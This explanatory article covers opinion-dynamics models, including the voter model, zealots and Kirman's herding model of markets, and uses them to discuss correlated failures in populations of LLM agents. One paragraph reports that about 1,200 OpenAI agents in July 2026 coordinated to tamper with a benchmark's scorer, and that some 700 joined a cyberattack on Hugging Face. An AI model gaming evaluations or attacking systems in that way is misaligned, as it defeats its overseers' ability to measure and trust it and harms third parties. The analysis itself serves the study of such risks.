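# The voter model, herding in finance and correlated failures among AI agents

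## What are opinion-dynamics models, and why apply them to AI agents?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how views spread and change in a population whose members influence one another. Its models deliberately reduce each person to a single choice, often just Yes or No, and a rule for changing it, in order to show what thousands of such people would do together. The best known, the voter model, dates from the 1970s, when mathematicians proposed it as a model of spatial conflict. Economists later used a close relative, which Alan Kirman had devised partly with ants in mind, to explain why investors so often act alike when there is no news. More recently, researchers have applied the same mathematics to populations of AI programs, out of concern that programs that copy one another, or that all run on the same underlying model, may make the same mistake at the same time.

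### Ten agents, two options

In these models, an *agent* is any member of the population that holds an opinion and can change it. It can represent a voter, a trader, an ant or a piece of software. Its *opinion* is the option it currently holds. *Opinion dynamics*, a long review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), defines an opinion as a subjective view, as opposed to a statement that is objectively true. The difference matters for AI agents, which often answer questions that have a right answer, because the models track who agrees with whom and not whether they are right.

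The *update rule* specifies how opinions change. Suppose six of ten agents hold opinion A and four hold B. In each step of the voter model, one agent is picked at random, a second is picked at random from the other nine, and the first adopts the second's opinion. A loses a member if the first agent holds A (a chance of 6/10) and the second holds B (4/9), which has a probability of 24/90, or about 27%. A gains a member if the first holds B (4/10) and the second holds A (6/9), which is also 24/90. The remaining 47% of the time, the two agents already agree and no opinion changes. The next change is therefore as likely to shrink A's majority as to enlarge it.

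The same ten agents behave quite differently if the agent picked at random looks at all nine others and joins the larger side. An A agent sees five As and four Bs, so it stays with A, while a B agent sees six As and three Bs, so it switches. Every change is now toward A, and eventually all ten agents hold A.

That end state, with everyone holding the same opinion, is *consensus*. Under either rule it is final, because nobody is left to copy the other option from. Starnini and colleagues distinguish models like the voter model, in which chance fluctuations eventually carry a finite population to consensus, from models in which a steady drift takes it there relatively fast. A population of AI agents could resemble either kind, and the two differ in how quickly the population settles and how often the initial majority wins.

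Both calculations needed only the totals, six and four, because every agent was equally exposed to every other. This is the *mean-field* or *well-mixed* assumption. If the ten agents instead form a ring and each can copy only its two neighbours, their arrangement matters too. When the six As are side by side, only the agents at the two borders between As and Bs have a neighbour that disagrees with them, and the chance that the next step of the voter model changes anything falls from 53% to 20%. When As and Bs are interleaved as far as possible, the chance rises to 80% with the same totals.

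Theorists like the well-mixed case because they can usually solve it exactly, but it describes most real systems poorly. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) points out that it rarely holds for deployed AI agents, because designers decide which agents can talk to which and some agents are far more active than others.

### A hundred errors

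*Correlated failure* means that many agents are wrong on the same occasion more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Suppose a firm runs 100 agents, each of which makes one decision a day and gets it wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the firm will see an average of five a day, though some days will have two and others eight. It should see more than ten errors in a day about once every three months, and the chance that all 100 agents are wrong on the same day is around 1 in 10<sup>130</sup>.

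If a second firm's agents always err together, the firm sees no errors on nineteen days out of twenty, on average, and 100 errors on the other.

The agents are equally reliable in both firms and make the same number of errors in the long run, so an auditor who tested them one at a time could not tell the firms apart. But if all 100 agents work on the same question and the firm goes with the majority, the first firm will almost never be wrong, while the second will be wrong one day in twenty, as if it had a single agent. Statisticians express this difference as a pairwise correlation, ρ, which is 0 in the first firm and 1 in the second. Most real populations will fall somewhere in between, and even a modest ρ can reduce a large group to the equivalent of far fewer independent opinions.

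Insurers care about this because they can plan for five claims a day much more easily than for 100 at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, treats the problem as one of accumulating risk. It puts the combined market share of three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) at 80%, so a flaw in one provider's model could quickly reach every application built on it. According to the paper, this danger is reduced because each provider keeps several families of models, which fail in different ways.

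Many agents can make the same error for two reasons. In *contagion*, the errors are correlated because the agents influence one another. For example, one agent misreads a company's report and posts a wrong profit figure, and the other 99 copy it. In *common cause*, the errors are correlated because the agents share something that leads each of them to the same mistake. For example, the report prints its losses in an unusual format, and all 100 agents run on the same model, which misreads that format every time, so they all get the figure wrong even if none of them posts anything. Both cases produce 100 wrong figures, but cutting the agents off from one another would prevent only the first.

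Failures can have a common cause even when no AI is involved. Engineers once hoped to make software safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the outputs are compared. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which recounts the experiment, explains that people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. It expects the problem to be worse when AI systems use one model to build, defend and test software, because everything they do comes from that same model.

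*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) separates the two routes, with conformity arising during interaction and "monoculture" arising from how the system was specified, but it also describes how they can combine. If several agents share a misconception from their common training data and then debate, the debate tends to settle on the majority view, and adding more identical agents strengthens the mistake. The voter model's update rule shows how copying turns different opinions into shared ones, but it doesn't explain why the opinions might have matched before any copying.

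It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts correlated failures because many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees that agents with the same base model or tools may fail together, but adds that evidence from deployed systems is still limited.

### LLM agents and their copies

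An *LLM agent* is a program that uses a large language model to decide what to do. The model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is, using billions of numbers set during training. The program gives the model text, such as instructions, recent messages or the latest price of a share. It then acts on the model's output, perhaps by placing an order or running some code, and feeds the result back into the model.

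Two agents are *copies of one model* when they run on the same trained parameters. This is the usual arrangement, because building agents on different models costs money and means maintaining and predicting more than one system.

Copies of a model can still disagree, because most programs draw each answer at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. If the model gives A a 70% chance and B a 30% chance, ten copies facing the same question will split seven to three on average. Their owners may also have given them different instructions (the *prompt*), and after running for a while the copies will have different histories, which become part of the text each one receives.

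The simulations by Passaro and colleagues show the mechanism in a simple form. Their agents play a naming game in which two agents meet, each produces one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Earlier researchers had described every possible memory to a real language model in words and extracted its probabilities of producing each word. The simulation draws each agent's word from these probabilities, so the researchers could run populations of up to 100,000 agents without querying a language model at each encounter. Two copies of the model with the same memory have the same probabilities but may draw different words, and copies that have met different partners may also have different probabilities.

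But random draws do not guarantee independent errors. Two models might each score 95% on an exam. The first has a 5% chance of getting any question wrong, so a hundred copies of it will scatter their errors, like the agents of the first firm. The second always gives the right answer to 95% of the questions and the same wrong answer to each of the rest, so its copies will all fail on the same questions, like those of the second firm.

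### Populations that already exist

Large groups of LLM agents already interact outside the laboratory. The best-documented public case is Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site meant only for AI agents. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 agents that posted or commented there between 27 January and 6 October 2026, producing 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The agents all run on the same agent software, OpenClaw, but differ in their owners' instructions, the context they have accumulated and what they happen to read on the site. Activity peaked near 124,000 agents a week around the launch and then fell by more than a factor of ten. Meta has bought the platform, according to DW.

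The site is a less clean example of interaction among AI agents than those figures suggest. According to an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which De Marzo and colleagues cite, about 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that the site's design let anyone with an access key post in an agent's name. It also reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the site.

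The agents on Moltbook talk to one another, but it is harder to establish whether they influence one another. Their collective activity mostly resembles that of people. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts attract most of the discussion and that commenting declines at about the same rate as on Twitter, so a ten-hour-old post draws new comments at roughly a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post. However, upvotes grow more slowly than discussion, whereas on Reddit the two grow at the same rate. The resemblance is weaker in individual interactions. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the agents hardly ever argue and that their votes carry little signal, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that direct interaction did not make agents more alike. These results can all be true, since quite different rules for individuals can produce similar group patterns.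 A busy message board therefore doesn't prove that the agents copy one another.

*Form Without Function* also offers a rough way to tell where the sameness on Moltbook comes from. When the agents' instructions changed, some habits, such as how much they posted, shifted overnight, but their uniform vocabulary and flattering tone did not. The paper attributes these persistent traits to the underlying models. If that is right, they are a mild example of common cause, because the agents sound alike without having learned it from each other.

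A more serious case came in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files as they worked together to tamper with a benchmark's automated scorer. Their effort led to a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, confirms the episode from the published investigations and adds that the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack joined gradually. Contagion would look like this, but the agents also ran on closely related models and faced the same kind of obstacle, so many might have arrived at the same plan with little persuasion. We cannot tell these two explanations apart from the sequence of events alone.

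Starnini and colleagues suggest that the tools of opinion dynamics could help researchers predict when AI agents will unintentionally act in unison, as in a stock-market flash crash, and test safeguards such as circuit breakers, which halt trading. They also caution that the agents are language models, trained on data that may be biased or incomplete. Members of the voter model only copy others, with no training data and no view on whether A is the better answer. An LLM agent may also copy, but it may instead resist the majority, or agree with the others before they communicate. These differences raise the question of which predictions from models built for people and ants also hold for LLM agents.

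## How does simple copying lead a whole population to one answer?

In the voter model, copying alone brings a finite population to consensus, although no single act of copying favours the larger side. Clifford and Sudbury proposed the model in 1973 to describe species competing for territory, where a site changes hands when a neighbouring species invades it. Holley and Liggett (1975) arrived at the same rule independently in *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model*. Each agent copies one neighbour at random, so its chance of switching on its turn equals the fraction of its neighbours that disagree with it. An agent that disagrees with 30% of its neighbours, for example, switches 30% of the time. Redner (2018), in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, attributes the model's exact solvability to this proportionality, and most of the results below depend on it.

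### The chance of taking over

When six of the ten agents held opinion A, A was as likely to gain an agent as to lose one. This is true of any split in a well-mixed population. If n of N agents hold A, a gain and a loss each have probability n(N−n)/(N(N−1)). The expected number of A agents after any number of steps therefore equals the current number.

The share of A stays constant only as an average over many runs. In any one run, it wanders until it reaches 0 or 100%. If A takes over with probability E, its average final share is E × 100% + (1−E) × 0%, which equals E. Since the average stays at the starting share, p, E must equal p. An opinion held by six of ten agents therefore has a 60% chance of becoming unanimous, and one held by a single agent in 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

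Adding more options does not change this. Redner points out that the two-way calculation still applies if we treat all of an opinion's rivals as a single opposing opinion. A wrong answer held by 5% of agents therefore has a 5% chance of taking over, whether the other 95% agree on the right answer or are split among twenty other answers.

Majorities win much more often under other rules. In one that Redner also analyses, three agents meet at random and all adopt whichever opinion at least two of them hold. Under this rule, an opinion that starts with 60 of 100 agents wins about 98% of the time, compared with 60% in the voter model, and one that starts with only five wins about once in 10<sup>24</sup> runs.

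### How long it takes

Redner measures time in updates per agent, so one unit of time is N steps. From a starting share p, the average time to consensus in a large well-mixed population is

T(p) = −N [p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p)].

The formula follows from what can happen in a single step, which takes 1/N of a unit of time. The step raises the share p by 1/N with probability p(1−p), lowers it by 1/N with the same probability, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The expected time T from p therefore equals 1/N plus the average of the expected times from the shares that can follow, weighted by their probabilities. For large N, this gives the differential equation p(1−p)T″ = −N. The formula is the solution with T = 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, where everyone already agrees.

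Starting from an even split, 100 agents need about 69 updates each on average to reach consensus, and 10,000 agents need about 6,931. At one update per agent an hour, the larger group would take more than nine months. Consensus takes longer in large populations because each step moves the share by only 1/N in a random direction, and a random walk needs on the order of N² steps to cover N places. Under the rule of three, which favours the majority, 10,000 agents would need only about 18 updates each.

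Agents reach consensus sooner when the initial split is lopsided. If five of 100 agents hold A, consensus takes an average of about 20 updates per agent, but the time depends heavily on which answer wins. Solving the same equation separately for each outcome gives about 16 updates per agent when A dies out, as small minorities usually do, and about 97 in the rare cases when A takes over.

### Tracing opinions backward

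Mathematicians usually study the voter model by tracing each agent's final opinion backward in time to the agent that started with it. If agent 7 copied agent 3, which had earlier copied agent 9, which had copied nobody before that, then agent 7 holds the opinion that agent 9 started with. The backward path moves from one agent to another at random, so it is a random walk.

When two agents' opinions are traced back in time, their trails can reach the same agent at the same moment. Before that moment the trails are identical, because an agent has only one opinion at a time and got it from only one place. Walks that merge like this are called *coalescing random walks*. *Random walks and diffusion on networks* (2016) likens each merger to two individuals having a common ancestor. In a finite population the trails keep merging until only one is left, so if copying continues long enough, every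 agent's opinion descends from a single agent.

In a well-mixed population, that ancestor is equally likely to be any of the N agents. If 60 of 100 began with A, the ancestor was one of them with probability 60%, which gives the same takeover probability as before without averaging over steps. The quality of the opinions doesn't matter, because the ancestor would be the same agent even if we drew up the whole history of who copies whom first and handed out the opinions afterwards.

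The trails also give an upper limit on the expected time to consensus. While k separate trails remain, the chance that the next step back merges two of them is k(k−1)/(N(N−1)). Adding up the expected waits between merges gives (N−1)² steps, or about 98 updates per agent when N is 100. About half of that time is spent waiting for the last two trails to merge. Consensus can't take longer than the trails take to merge into one, and it often comes sooner because the last few ancestors may have started with the same opinion. *On the coalescence time of reversible random walks* (2010) uses this limit to bound the consensus time on any network.

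### Five wrong agents in a hundred

Now suppose that A is a wrong answer and that five of 100 agents start with it, while the other 95 are right. If the agents copy one another until they agree, the error rate averaged over many runs is still 5%, because the expected share of agents holding A never changes. But all the errors now occur in 5% of runs, in which all 100 agents end up wrong.

If 100 agents with independent 5% error rates vote without copying, the chance that at least 51 of them are wrong is about 4 in 10<sup>39</sup>. If the same agents first copy one another until they all agree and then vote, the majority is wrong 5% of the time. The vote then adds nothing, because the unanimous answer is the original answer of one agent picked at random, and the other 99 no longer affect the result.

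Copying does damage well before consensus because it correlates the agents' errors. If their initial errors are independent, the correlation ρ between two agents' errors equals the probability that both answers trace back to the same starting agent. Among 100 agents, ρ reaches about 0.18 after ten updates each and about 0.5 after 35. The wrong answer is also more likely to hold a majority at some point than to take over the whole population. If five agents start with the wrong answer, it has a 5/51 chance, or about 10%, of reaching 51 agents before dying out. In roughly half of those cases, it later dies out anyway.

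The 5% figure depends on the voter model's assumption that agents copy right and wrong answers equally readily. Even a slight preference changes the figure a lot, because its effect adds up over thousands of acts of copying. Suppose that each time an agent meets an answer it doesn't hold, it is 5% less likely to adopt a wrong one than a right one. The number of wrong agents then follows a slightly biased random walk, and the standard gambler's-ruin formula gives them about a 0.2% chance of taking over. If agents are instead 5% less likely to adopt the right answer, perhaps because the wrong one sounds more plausible, the chance rises to about 23%.

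### Lattices and random contacts

Agents that can copy only their neighbours still reach consensus if there are finitely many of them and a chain of contacts links every pair. As Liggett (1997) summarises in *Stochastic Models of Interacting Systems*, any two agents on an infinite one- or two-dimensional grid eventually come to agree, but in three or more dimensions both opinions survive forever. Clifford and Sudbury had already called this distinction remarkable in their work on territories.

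Each agent's opinion can be traced backward from agent to agent along a random walk. On a line or a plane, two such walks are certain to meet, so any two agents' opinions eventually trace back to the same source. In three dimensions, two walks that start next to each other have about a 66% chance of never meeting. Neighbours whose walks never meet have independent opinions, so if the population started evenly split, about a third of neighbouring pairs will still disagree however long one waits. Any overall split can persist in this way. *Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs* (Capannoli and den Hollander, 2024) describes this as remarkable because the voter model has no adjustable parameter.

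Real populations are finite, and the dimension also determines how long they take to agree. Starnini and colleagues report that the time to consensus among N agents grows as N² on a line, as N ln N on a plane and as N in three or more dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 agents would need 100 million updates each on a line, 92,000 on a plane and 10,000 in three or more dimensions. An infinite population on a line is sure to agree, but a finite one takes longest there, so agents on a long line could easily remain divided for as long as anyone observed them.

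A population whose contacts are chosen at random behaves much more like a well-mixed one. den Hollander (2024), in *Evolution of Discordance*, describes results for large networks in which every agent has the same number of contacts, d, and the links are otherwise random. The overall share changes as it does in a well-mixed population, but more slowly by a factor of (d−1)/(d−2). Consensus takes twice as long with three contacts each, and 12.5% longer with ten. Agents also come to agree with more of their contacts early on. If each has three and the population starts evenly split, the proportion of linked pairs that disagree soon falls from 50% to about 25%, then stays there for a long time before falling to zero.

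All of this assumes that opinions don't affect who is in contact with whom. Den Hollander also reviews models in which agents can drop a contact that disagrees with them and link to another agent instead. Such a population can split into two groups that each agree internally, with no links between them.

### Well-connected agents

On a grid, every agent has the same number of neighbours, so each is equally likely to be the common ancestor whose starting opinion everyone ends up holding. When some agents have many more contacts than others, they are no longer equally likely to be the ancestor, and an opinion's chance of taking over no longer follows the rule that it equals the opinion's starting share. Sood and Redner, in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, show that an opinion's weighted share stays constant on average if each agent is weighted by its number of contacts.

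Their most extreme case is a star, in which the outer agents are all linked to one central agent and to no one else. If the centre is wrong and 99 outer agents are right, the wrong answer has a 50% chance of taking over, because a backward trail alternates between the centre and an outer agent and so spends half its time at the centre. If only one outer agent is wrong, the chance is 1 in 198. The time to consensus hardly grows with the number of outer agents.

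Less extreme networks show the same effect. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 agents have 100 contacts each and the rest have five. If only the well-connected 1% start out wrong, their answer has about a 17% chance of taking over, because they have 17% of all the contacts. Sood and Redner's formula for the consensus time replaces N with Nμ₁²/μ₂, where μ₁ is the average number of contacts and μ₂ is the average of the squared number of contacts. In this example, starting from an even split, that shortens the consensus time from 6,931 updates per agent to about 1,970. The formula assumes that well-connected agents link to one another no more often than they would by chance, although such links made little difference in Sood and Redner's simulations.

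An agent's influence also depends on the direction of copying. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (Sood, Antal and Redner, 2007) compares the voter model with an "invasion process", in which the agent picked first imposes its opinion on a random neighbour instead of adopting the neighbour's. An agent's chance of converting everyone is then inversely proportional to its number of contacts, so being well connected becomes a handicap. For the agent at the centre of the star, the chance falls from 50% to about 1 in 9,800, because the 99 outer agents constantly overwrite its opinion, while it can overwrite only one of theirs at a time.

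### Agents that never change their minds

So far every agent has been equally willing to copy. Redner considers agents that differ in how readily they switch, and finds that an agent's influence on the final answer is inversely proportional to how readily it switches. If the five wrong agents in the earlier example switch a tenth as readily as the other 95, they count as 50 agents, and the chance that their answer takes over rises from 5% to 50/145, or about 34%.

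A *committed agent*, or zealot, is the limiting case: it never switches, but others can copy it. In a finite, connected population with one committed agent, consensus is possible only on that agent's opinion, so everyone is certain to adopt it eventually, even if all the others start with the opposite one. In the backward picture, any trail that reaches the committed agent stops there, and every trail eventually does. With one committed agent and 99 others in a well-mixed population, adding up the waits as before gives an average of about 162 updates per agent for all the trails to reach it. If only the committed agent starts out wrong, the average error rate rises from 1% to 100%, so the conservation law no longer holds.

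In an infinite population, the outcome again depends on dimension. Mobilia's *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* studies a slightly weaker zealot, which its neighbours can persuade but which keeps returning to its favoured opinion on its own. On a line or a plane, it eventually converts everyone, though extremely slowly on a plane. In three dimensions, its influence fades with distance. In one worked case with an evenly split starting population, an agent about three steps away ends up sharing the zealot's favoured opinion 51.7% of the time.

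Committed agents on both sides make consensus impossible because neither group ever changes its opinion. In *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) try to explain why elections are never unanimous, noting that winners of two-way US presidential races have received between 48% and 61% of the vote. In their model, the opinion of a well-mixed population keeps fluctuating, and the size of the fluctuations depends on the number of committed agents, not their share of the population. With one on each side, every split is equally likely in the long run, so the population spends a tenth of its time with more than 90% of agents on a given side. With 50 on each side, the split typically stays within about five percentage points of even, whether there are 1,000 agents or a million. The model can produce swings that resemble the election results, but the comparison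 is only qualitative.

If the two sides have unequal numbers of committed agents, each answer's average share of the population settles at its share of the committed agents. With one agent committed to the wrong answer and 19 to the right one, the average error rate is 5%, the same as in the example of five in a hundred. But in a large population, the wrong answer holds a majority only about 1/500,000 of the time in the long run, compared with 5% of runs when everyone copies. This helps only if the committed agents are mostly right, and the model provides no way to tell which ones are.

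In a population with committed agents, an ordinary agent has a fixed chance of copying one of them at each update, whatever the other ordinary agents think. It therefore behaves as if it sometimes changed its opinion without copying anyone. *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (2017) makes this equivalence precise. Kirman added the same kind of spontaneous change to copying in his model of ants and investors.

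## How did herding models explain swings in financial markets?

### Two equal food sources

When ants have two identical food sources near their nest, most of the colony feeds at one for a while and then moves to the other, even though the food has not changed. The entomologists who discovered this took care to make the options equal. Carro, Toral and San Miguel (2013) recount in *Signal amplification in an agent-based herding model* that the entomologists got equivalent results with a single food source and two identical paths to it.

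Ants recruit one another to food, so copying can explain why they crowd at one source but not why they later switch to another. In the voter model, a population that reaches consensus stays there. In *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* (1993), Kirman accounted for the switch by letting ants occasionally change source on their own. This version is called the *Kirman model* or *noisy voter model*. People choosing between restaurants had shown the same pattern, and Kirman proposed that the "herding" and "epidemics" economists had described in financial markets were the long-run behaviour of the same random process.

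### Three regimes

Each of N agents holds opinion A or B. An agent changes its opinion on its own at rate a. At rate h, it also looks at an agent picked at random from the whole population and adopts that agent's opinion, so copying makes it switch at rate h times the share on the other side. If n agents hold A, then

- n rises by one at rate (N−n)(a + hn/N), and
- n falls by one at rate n(a + h(N−n)/N).

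With a = 0 this is the voter model. With any larger a, consensus is no longer final, so we have to ask how much time the population spends at each split of opinion rather than which opinion wins.

In the long run, the population must move from n to n+1 as often as it moves back. If P(n) is the share of time it spends with n agents holding A, then P(n) times the rate of rising from n equals P(n+1) times the rate of falling from n+1. Writing α for aN/h, this gives

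P(n+1)/P(n) = (N−n)(n+α) / [(n+1)(N−n−1+α)].

The distribution with these ratios is the *beta-binomial* with both parameters equal to α:

P(n) = C(N,n) B(n+α, N−n+α) / B(α,α),

where C(N,n) is the number of ways to choose n agents from N and B is the beta function. The spontaneous changes have the same effect as α committed agents on each side, so at α = 1 every split is equally likely. Below 1, which means that a/h is less than 1/N, the distribution has a peak at each end, and the population is in the *bimodal phase*. Above 1, it has a single peak at an even split.

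In a market of 200 traders who each look at another trader once a day on average, the dividing line is at a = 1/200 per day, which means each trader changes its mind on its own once every 200 days. At that rate, at least 90% of the traders are on the same side 21% of the time. If they change their minds on their own only once every 1,000 days, α is 0.2, majorities of at least 90% exist 68% of the time, and the traders are unanimous a third of the time. If they change their minds on their own every 20 days, α is 10, the share of either opinion mostly stays between 39% and 61%, and such large majorities occur less than 0.01% of the time.

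In Kirman's original version, agents meet in pairs, and one converts the other with a fixed probability. *Stochastic Behavioral Asset pricing Models*, a survey, simulates this with 100 agents and an 85% chance of conversion. When the chance of a spontaneous change is 2%, the population stays near an even split, but when it is 0.2%, the population swings between near-unanimous extremes. Even at 0.2%, the population averages an even split over time, although that is its least likely state.

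This kind of explanation was unusual in economics. Moran, Fosset and colleagues (2020), in *Schrödinger's ants*, note that most economic models look for the equilibrium where a system will settle, and need a large outside shock to move the system away from it. In Kirman's model, the population never settles at any split between the two options. The majority changes sides even though the agents are identical, neither option is better and nothing changes outside the population.

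The same family of distributions fits the movements of some fishing fleets. In *From Ants to Fishing Vessels*, Moran, Fosset and colleagues (2021) used tracking data from 2012 to 2016 on 108 trawlers from Ancona and 118 from Pescara, two Italian ports about 150 km apart. The boats mostly fished near home, but sometimes many went to the other port's waters together. These excursions typically faded over 11 days for one fleet and 33 for the other. The share of fishing time that each fleet spent near home closely follows a beta distribution, the large-population form of Kirman's result, but the distribution is lopsided because each fleet prefers its own waters. Copying would produce this pattern, but boats could also leave together because they had all noticed that the fish had gone.

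### The time between swings

More eager copying does not make the agents return to an even split any faster on average. The average change in n per unit of time is the rate at which n rises minus the rate at which it falls. The copying terms in the two rates are both hn(N−n)/N, so they cancel and leave a(N−2n). If x is the share of agents holding A, the expected gap between x and one half therefore shrinks at rate 2a, whatever the value of h.

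If each of the 200 traders changes their mind independently every 1,000 days, market sentiment has a memory of 1/(2a), or 500 days, where a is the rate of independent changes per trader. Moran and colleagues derived the same time from a full solution of the model and confirmed in simulations that it sets the timescale for switching from one side to the other.

The voter model's takeover rule explains why h drops out. When all N agents hold B, each defects on its own at rate a, so defections begin at a total rate of aN. A lone defector has a 1/N chance of converting everyone, so takeovers happen at a rate of about aN × 1/N = a, or once every 1,000 days. The memory is half as long because flips in both directions erase it. Stronger copying settles each defection sooner, usually by bringing the defector back to B, but doesn't change the odds. This argument holds only when defections are rare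 enough for one to be settled before the next begins, whereas the 2a result is exact in every regime.

Copying does affect how quickly an evenly split population picks a side. Moran and colleagues' solution gives a characteristic time of 1/(4a + 2h/N), which is about 71 days for these traders. If a regulator persuaded them to copy one another half as often, near-unanimity would be rarer, but market sentiment would last as long as before.

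### From opinions to prices

To explain prices, a model of opinions must also specify who buys and who sells. Alfarano, Lux and Wagner (2005), in *Time-Variation of Higher Moments in a Financial Market with Heterogeneous Agents*, use Kirman's process to model how *noise traders*, who trade on mood, switch between optimism and pessimism. Each optimist buys a fixed amount, T<sub>c</sub>, and each pessimist sells the same amount. The N<sub>f</sub> *fundamentalists* estimate the share's true value, p<sub>f</sub>, and buy when the price p is below it or sell when the price is above it. They differ from contrarians, who would sell simply because others were buying. The fundamentalists' total demand is N<sub>f</sub>T<sub>f</sub> ln(p<sub>f</sub>/p), where T<sub>f</sub> is their average trading volume.

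The price settles where the two groups' demands cancel:

ln(p/p<sub>f</sub>) = (n<sub>+</sub> − n<sub>−</sub>) T<sub>c</sub> / (N<sub>f</sub>T<sub>f</sub>),

where n<sub>+</sub> and n<sub>−</sub> are the numbers of optimists and pessimists. Suppose there are 200 noise traders who trade one share each, and the fundamentalists together sell about 20 shares for every 1% by which the price exceeds its true value. With 120 optimists and 80 pessimists, the price is about 2% too high. If everyone is optimistic, it is about 10% too high.

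The same example shows how calm and turbulent periods arise. When the traders are evenly split and each looks at another once a day, about 100 of them change their minds each day. These changes mostly cancel out, but the remainder typically moves the price by about 1%. When 198 of the 200 agree, only about four change their minds each day, and the price typically moves by about 0.2%. Prices are therefore calm while the traders agree, even on a price that is far too high, and turbulent while the crowd is changing sides.

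Kirman had instead applied the process to traders who choose between two ways of forecasting an exchange rate. Fundamentalists expect the rate to return to its underlying value, while chartists expect its recent trend to continue. When chartists are in the majority, their forecasts can feed a bubble. As *Stochastic Behavioral Asset Pricing Models* points out, errors that spread by recruitment don't cancel out among many traders, so they affect the price.

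Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi combined the two schemes in 1999. Their chartists are either optimists or pessimists, and traders can also switch between chartism and fundamentalism, influenced by the size of each group, the price trend and each strategy's apparent profits. According to *Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (2011), fundamentalists are usually in the majority and the market is calm, but when chartists become numerous, they alternate rapidly between optimism and pessimism, and the price swings with them.

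### Fat tails and clustered volatility

Economists judge these models mainly by whether they reproduce two regularities found in nearly all markets. *Fat tails* means that large price changes are much more common than a normal distribution would allow. If daily changes were normally distributed, a move of five standard deviations would happen about once in 7,000 years of trading. In real markets, the frequency of large moves falls roughly as a power of their size. With an exponent of 3, doubling the size of a move makes it only eight times rarer. *Volatility clustering* means that large changes, up or down, tend to follow large ones, and small changes tend to follow small ones. Yesterday's move therefore helps predict the size of today's but not its direction.

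A rival explanation is that if markets are efficient, prices reflect news at once, so fat tails and clustering in prices must come from the same patterns in the news. Alfarano and colleagues object that this can hardly be tested, presumably because nobody has an independent measure of how important each news item is. Herding models offer a mechanism that researchers can at least simulate.

The Lux–Marchesi model produces both regularities. According to *Econophysics* (2009), a review, its simulated price changes have tail exponents roughly between 1.9 and 4.6, and the size of the changes stays correlated for a long time while their direction does not. But *Price Drops, Fluctuations, and Correlation in a Multi-Agent Model of Stock Markets* reran the model with its original settings and 500 agents, and found that the correlation in volatility decayed exponentially. In real markets, it is usually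 thought to decay more slowly, as a power law. It is also hard to tell which part of the model causes these regularities, because it combines herding, trend-following and profit-seeking.

In *Volatility Cluster and Herding*, Friedrich Wagner tried to isolate herding by comparing several models with the DAX, the main German share index. The comparison used 784 trading days from 1996 to 1999 and, for long-run correlations, data from 1969 to 2002. It also included a new measure, the waiting time between price changes above a given size. If changes were independent, these waits would follow a simple formula. The DAX had more short waits and more long waits than this formula predicts, and the excess grew steadily with the size of the changes.

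Kirman's model with two groups of noise traders and a fixed number of fundamentalists failed this test. It has turbulent and quiet periods, but price changes are all of similar size within a turbulent period and almost zero outside it, so clustering doesn't strengthen with the size of the changes as it does in the DAX. Near-unanimity also produces far too many days when the price hardly moves. The correlation in volatility fades too quickly, and Wagner could correct that only by setting α to about 0.5, which made the distribution of price changes totally unrealistic.

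Another problem is that the price equation limits how far the price can stray from its true value. In the example with 200 noise traders, the price can never be more than about 10% too high. A fundamentalist who knew this could sell near the limit and be sure of a profit, which is rarely possible in real markets.

Wagner addressed this by letting noise traders become fundamentalists and vice versa, with herding among optimists, pessimists and fundamentalists. This version matched the DAX about as well as the Lux–Marchesi model, or better, and Wagner concluded that herding was the dominant mechanism in both. In Wagner's version, however, the quantity corresponding to α for optimists and pessimists is 2, which puts them in the single-peaked regime. Most of the price changes come from traders moving between noise trading and fundamentalism. The DAX data are therefore consistent with copying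 among traders, but not with optimists and pessimists alternating in the way the ants crowd one side and then the other.

Other successful versions also add something to Kirman's process. *Why a Simple Herding Model May Generate the Stylized Facts* (Franke and Westerhoff, 2011) has traders rush toward fundamentalism when the price strays too far from fundamental value, and gives chartists' demand a stronger random component. *Agent based reasoning for the non-linear stochastic models of long-range memory* (Kononovicius and Gontis, 2011) has agents meet more often when the market is volatile, which produces fat tails and long memory with adjustable exponents. Since several different additions work, a good match with the two regularities is weak evidence for any particular addition.

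### Swings in large markets

Real markets have many more than 200 traders, and in the model as described so far, the swings disappear as the number of traders grows. α equals aN/h, so it increases with N even if individual traders behave the same way. If each trader looks at another once a day and changes its mind on its own every 1,000 days, a market of 200 traders is in the bimodal phase, but a market of 1,000 is at the dividing line. With 10,000 traders, the share of optimists typically stays within 11 percentage points of one half, and with a million it stays within about one. As the market grows, the random gains and losses from copying increasingly cancel out, while the pull toward an even split remains equally strong.

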